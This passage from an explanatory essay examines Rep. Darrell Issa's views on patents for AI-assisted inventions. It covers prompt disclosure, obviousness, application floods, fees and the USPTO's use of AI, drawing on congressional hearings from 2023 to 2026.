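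Issa welcomed the change when John Squires, Vidal's successor, appeared before the subcommittee on March 25, 2026. According to an unofficial transcript by Crouch (2026), *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, he thanked Squires for "clarifying in AI, the pathway to patentability" and called the departure from the Biden administration's policy "thoughtful". The next day, his office praised guidelines that "support the use of AI as a tool for innovation" in a press release, *Issa notes Trump USPTO achievements, urges utilization of PTAB* (Office of Congressman Darrell Issa, 2026). Issa expected that more guidance would have to come from the director or, if necessary, from Congress. But he asked Squires about other subjects, chiefly the board that hears challenges to granted patents, and did not ask how much a person must contribute to an invention.

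He also told the hearing that the idea of AI-assisted production being neither copyrightable nor patentable was now "in our tail lights". But the 2024 guidance had never barred patents on AI-assisted inventions, and Landau had quoted it to Issa on this point. Even for copyright, the witnesses in 2024 had described a policy of protecting the human-made parts of a work and excluding the rest.

A more generous reading is that Issa meant inventions with too little human contribution to pass the 2024 test, such as the first transaxle. But those are probably still unpatentable under the 2025 guidance.

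## What changes to patent law and practice has Issa suggested?

Most of Issa's suggestions concern what applicants should disclose, what they should pay and how the USPTO should handle the volume of applications. He made the most specific one near the end of the April 2024 hearing, when he asked Claire Laporte of Ginkgo Bioworks whether people who invent with AI should have to reveal their prompts.

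### Disclosing the prompts

After Laporte urged the subcommittee to get rid of the 2024 guidance, Issa asked about replacing its tests with something simpler. He said that applicants in electronics almost always show the tools involved, which now means a computer, and that perhaps the USPTO should just say "tell us your prompts and tell us the AI library that you used". He did not define "library", but a few minutes earlier he had used the word for collections of pictures and video that AI companies train on, so he may have meant the training data, the model or both.

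Issa wanted a person of ordinary skill to be able to repeat the work. He also wanted someone to be able to judge whether the invention was obvious, based on whether it had taken a few prompts or many. He said the USPTO was concerned about inventions that were "basically machine-created and therefore obvious to anyone who has the machine".

The replies are clearly Laporte's, although the House Judiciary Committee's transcript lists them under the name of Sandra Aistars, a copyright professor who also testified that day. Issa addressed the question to Laporte by name, and the person answering talks about "my company" and its patents on DNA sequences.

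Laporte said that Ginkgo patents the biological product, not the AI that helped find it. If she made a new enzyme, she said, she would have to teach people how to make and use it, and her prompts and data were irrelevant to that. She added that companies were likely to develop proprietary AI systems on proprietary data. Issa objected that someone of ordinary skill would not have the company's undisclosed "special sauce", and that the country grants patents so that society is richer 20 years later. Laporte agreed with the aim, but said anyone could use the enzyme by then. Issa said he appreciated that and returned to copyright.

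Issa still phrased this as a question, but he seemed to like the idea more than the ban he had asked about in 2023. His question began with "shouldn't", and he returned to the idea twice after Laporte objected.

### Two enzymes

Suppose two companies each want an enzyme that breaks down a plastic in cold water. At the first, a chemist types one request into a public AI model, receives a sequence, has the enzyme made and finds that it works. At the second, scientists spend a year working with a private model trained on the company's own experiments. They test hundreds of rounds of candidates, changing their instructions after each failure.

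Both applications give the enzyme's sequence and explain how to produce and use it. A skilled person could follow either one without knowing that AI was involved, so Laporte is right about enablement. The prompts would add little anyway, because the same prompt can produce a different answer the next day, and the second company's prompts are useless to anyone without its model.

Issa's worry is more serious if the second company claims every enzyme that performs the function, rather than one sequence. The company would then have to teach people how to make the other enzymes, and if the only practical way is to use its private model, a description that leaves out the model may not be enough. Laporte was talking about specific genetic constructs, which don't raise this problem.

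The prompts are more useful for judging obviousness. If any skilled person would have asked the public model for roughly the same thing and received roughly the same enzyme, the first company has a weak case for a patent. An examiner could rerun the prompt, but the test would be fair only on the model as it stood before the filing date. People outside the second company could not have obtained its enzyme this way, so it is less likely to be obvious.

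But the number of prompts is a poor measure. One prompt to a private model might produce an enzyme that no outsider could have found, while three hundred careless prompts to a public model might produce the answer everyone gets. Laporte had also cited the rule that morning that how someone makes an invention does not count against its patentability. An examiner could treat the prompts as evidence of what skilled people could do, but could not reject the enzyme just because it was quick to find.

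The prompts would also show who conceived the enzyme. The first chemist had a goal and received an answer, so she is probably not an inventor under either version of the guidance. Issa offered disclosure as an alternative to the 2024 tests, but an examiner who read her single prompt would have good evidence that the application lacked a human inventor, and under *Thaler v. Vidal* the USPTO could not ignore that evidence. Issa's proposal would probably have led to more inquiries into inventorship.

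The second company would bear most of the burden. The USPTO publishes most applications, so competitors could read a record of the company's research strategy. Deborah Ross had asked Laporte about a similar idea, a formal record of what the people and the AI system each contributed. Laporte replied that Ginkgo kept good records, but that its ways of approaching a problem were trade secrets and the law had never required inventors to describe their thought process. The USPTO could perhaps read the prompts in confidence. That would help examiners judge obviousness, but it would not teach the public anything, and teaching the public was half of Issa's purpose.

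Applicants already have to disclose some of what they learn from AI. Under the USPTO's Rule 56, they must tell the office about information they know to be material to patentability, which is a much narrower duty than handing over every prompt. Akopyan (2026), in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS*, explains that an exchange with an AI system can trigger this duty because of the information it gave the applicant, not because AI was involved. For example, if a chatbot mentions an old paper describing the same enzyme as the application, the applicant may have to disclose the paper.

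Issa's idea is hard to reconcile with his promise, that same morning, to be "forward leaning" about protection. It would impose a new duty only on people who invent with AI, which was Laporte's complaint about the 2024 guidance. He may have seen disclosure as a fair condition for broad protection. But the 2025 guidance, which he later praised, classes AI with laboratory equipment, and patent law does not make biologists list every instrument they used to develop an enzyme. Issa did not mention prompts when he questioned Squires in March 2026.

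### When everyone has the same tool

Landau thought that AI would change the obviousness test whether or not applicants disclosed anything, because the availability of AI raises the level of ordinary skill. If Albert Einstein and Landau's six-year-old son can ask an AI tool the same question and get the same answer, he said, it is hard to argue that either has invented anything patentable. (That is the version in the prepared text on Patent Progress. At the hearing, Landau added himself to the experiment.)

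Laporte nearly agreed. In her exchange with Zoe Lofgren about protein structures, she said that using the public prediction tools had become part of ordinary skill in the field. She thought private AI systems might be different because they give some people an advantage over others. The same distinction between public and private tools applies to the two enzymes.

An uncomfortable consequence of Landau's argument is that the standard would rise even for people who never use AI. A chemist might spend ten years at the bench to find the cold-water enzyme and still lose the patent because an ordinary colleague could have asked a public model for it. This would be correct, since effort does not count, but AI could then prevent human inventors from getting patents without being an inventor itself. The argument is also limited because it assumes that an ordinary person would have known what to ask,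 and sometimes the question is the clever part of an invention.

It also weakens the case for disclosing prompts, because an examiner applying Landau's test needs to know which tools were common in the field, not which ones the applicant used.

Landau wanted applicants to say whether they had used AI. He told Jerrold Nadler, the senior Democrat on the full committee, that the 2024 guidance left each examiner to decide whether to ask, and that a question on the application form would put applicants on record. Answering would take honest applicants little effort. But as AI becomes routine, nearly everyone will answer yes, so examiners will learn very little from the question. Laporte opposed AI disclosure requirements generally because she thought they could inhibit legitimate inventions.

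The USPTO has since used AI to improve its searches for prior art, the earlier patents and publications that examiners use to judge whether an invention is obvious. According to Crouch's unofficial transcript of the March 2026 hearing, Squires said that an AI system now lists the ten most relevant items before an examiner's first decision. In a pilot program, applicants see the results early and can amend their claims, prepare their arguments, or abandon the application and file a better one.

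Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, asked what safeguards kept such tools from narrowing the search. Squires said a human would always be involved, but he did not explain how the office would notice a document the system had missed. He also did not say whether examiners should now assume that a person of ordinary skill has an AI system, the question Landau had raised two years earlier.

### The flood

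Landau also worried about the number of applications. He said that more than half of US patents already went to foreign inventors, and that the USPTO had changed its trademark rules to deal with a flood of inaccurate and possibly fraudulent applications from China. If AI output were patentable, a foreign adversary could flood the office with applications for AI-generated inventions. The office would be overwhelmed or would grant patents that foreign owners could use against American companies. Issa had described much the same scenario in October 2023.

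Nadler identified a weakness in this argument. Examiners have to spend time on bad applications even if they reject them, so he asked why guidance on inventorship would affect a flood of applications. Landau conceded that the guidance would mostly affect applicants acting in good faith. An adversary willing to file applications for thousands of machine-made inventions is presumably also willing to name a person as the inventor of each one. Landau suggested adopting measures the office had used for trademarks, where it had set up a task force and carried out more random audits. Laporte did not think the risk of "massive amounts of anything coming from China" justified a change in policy.

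By March 2026, Squires was describing the problem as "flooding the zone". He said AI fraud detection had helped the USPTO remove more than 70,000 baseless filings in just under a year, though many seem to have been for trademarks. He had also announced a rule requiring a US practitioner to file papers with the patent office, so that someone would be accountable for them. Unlike a stricter inventorship test, these measures might work against applicants who lie.

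### Longer applications and busier examiners

At the same hearing, Issa was concerned about the length of applications as well as their number. He said AI could expand an application that once had ten claims and a few dependent ones into one with thousands. Examiners had about 17 or 18 hours for each application, and he did not believe they could get a thousand claims right in that time, which works out to about 65 seconds per claim at 18 hours.

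Issa wanted Congress to seriously consider multi-tiered fees for long or complex applications, which he said Squires had requested. The USPTO has long charged extra for claims beyond a set number, so the proposal is presumably for a steeper scale.

Very long applications are also an inventorship problem, though Issa did not mention this. If a chemist conceives one enzyme and an AI system writes claims to 900 variants, she may not have conceived most of those variants. A higher fee would discourage her from filing the extra claims, but it would not make her the inventor of what they cover.

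Issa also wanted the USPTO to use AI. In some new technologies, he said, it was virtually impossible to recruit or train enough examiners. He expected more than a million applications a year in the foreseeable future, with over half coming from abroad and the largest foreign share from China. He thought examiners would need sophisticated tools to tell whether an applicant had really invented something. Squires agreed about the tools and wanted each examiner to manage a group of AI agents. He reported that the backlog, which had peaked at 837,932 unexamined applications, was down by 50,000.

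Issa warned that these tools would be expensive to build and maintain, but six months later he was reluctant to renew the USPTO's power to set its own fees. The subcommittee held a hearing on that power on September 2, 2026, announced in the House Judiciary Committee's *Renewal of USPTO Fee Setting Authority* (2026). IPWatchdog's *Issa Hesitant to Renew USPTO Fee-Setting Authority Amid PTAB Changes* reported that Issa asked whether the office wasn't already "flush with cash". He suggested that Congress could go back to authorizing fees directly unless the USPTO showed it was fully carrying out the America Invents Act. Congress had just extended the fee-setting power, but only through December 12.

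His complaint was about the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, where companies can challenge granted patents, and not about AI. In March he said the board used to take up 80 to 90 percent of challenges and now turned away about 80 percent. This matters for AI because if it helps weak patents get through examination, someone has to remove them afterwards, and doing so is cheaper at the board than in court. Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, cited average costs of about half a million dollars at the board and $5 million in district court. But the board's main procedure covers only novelty and obviousness, based on earlier patents and publications. A competitor could use it to argue that the first company's enzyme was obvious, but would have to go to court to argue that nobody conceived it.

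Two September witnesses gave reasons to consider fees and AI together. Morgan Reed, president of ACT, a trade group for smaller technology companies, warned that generative AI makes drafting large numbers of applications cheaper and faster. Melissa Wasserman, a law professor at the University of Texas, pointed out that applicants' upfront fees cover only about half the cost of examination. Fees on granted patents cover the rest, so the patent office loses money on a flood of applications that it rejects. Wasserman wanted Congress to consider collecting more of the cost earlier, while keeping discounts for small applicants. Higher upfront fees would deter mass filing more directly than a charge for extra claims, because they would also apply to someone who files thousands of short applications.

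### Who should change the rules

Issa has left open whether the USPTO's director or Congress should act on AI inventorship. The USPTO could carry out some of his ideas itself, such as adding a question about AI to its forms. A duty to disclose prompts is more likely to need Congress, because enablement and obviousness are requirements of the Patent Act, and judges would not have to accept a USPTO interpretation that added this duty to them.

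In April 2024, the witnesses mostly told Congress not to change the law. Kristelia Garcia, a copyright professor at Georgetown, said it was too early for legislation because she would not yet know what to ask for. Nadler said that doing nothing is sometimes Congress's "best fallback position". Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that Garcia's advice made him "a little queasy about ceding legislative authority to the courts or to regulators". Garcia was speaking about copyright, but Johnson's objection applies at least as well to patents, where the USPTO has since replaced its own guidance.

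Speaking about patents in March 2026, Johnson said in his prepared remarks, "When the Director changes, so can agency rules", and argued that Congress should decide such questions (Johnson 2026, *Subcommittee Ranking Member Johnson's Opening Statement at Hearing*). Thomas Massie disagreed, saying that elections should matter and that policy may change with them as long as the laws and the patents already granted do not.

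Coke Morgan Stewart, who ran the USPTO before Squires, has also come to favor lasting rules from Congress. In a November speech, *IP at a Crossroads*, Stewart (2026) named eligibility, challenges to patents and remedies as the subjects Congress should settle. She did not list inventorship, and the patent bills that members discussed with Squires in March were not about it either. The PREVAIL Act deals with repeated challenges at the board, and the RESTORE Act deals with court orders against infringers. Issa told Squires that, if he could, his last legislative act would be to stop the USPTO from calling off board cases already under way.

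Issa has little time left to pursue these changes because he leaves Congress in January 2027. He announced on March 6, 2026 that he would not seek re-election, according to Ballotpedia's *Rep. Darrell Issa becomes the 55th U.S. House member* (2026). CBS News' *GOP Rep. Darrell Issa of California says he will retire* reported that he chose to retire rather than fight a difficult race in a redrawn district. Democrats are taking control of both chambers, and several other members who follow intellectual property are leaving, according to MLex's *US midterm elections reshape congressional IP leadership, cloud patent reform prospects*.

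The next chair of the subcommittee will therefore be a Democrat, and Johnson said in March that he hoped to have the job. He may be less pleased than Issa with the 2025 guidance, since in 2024 he applauded President Biden and Kathi Vidal for addressing how much AI is too much. But he has also complained about patent rules that change with each administration, and returning to the 2024 approach would change them again.
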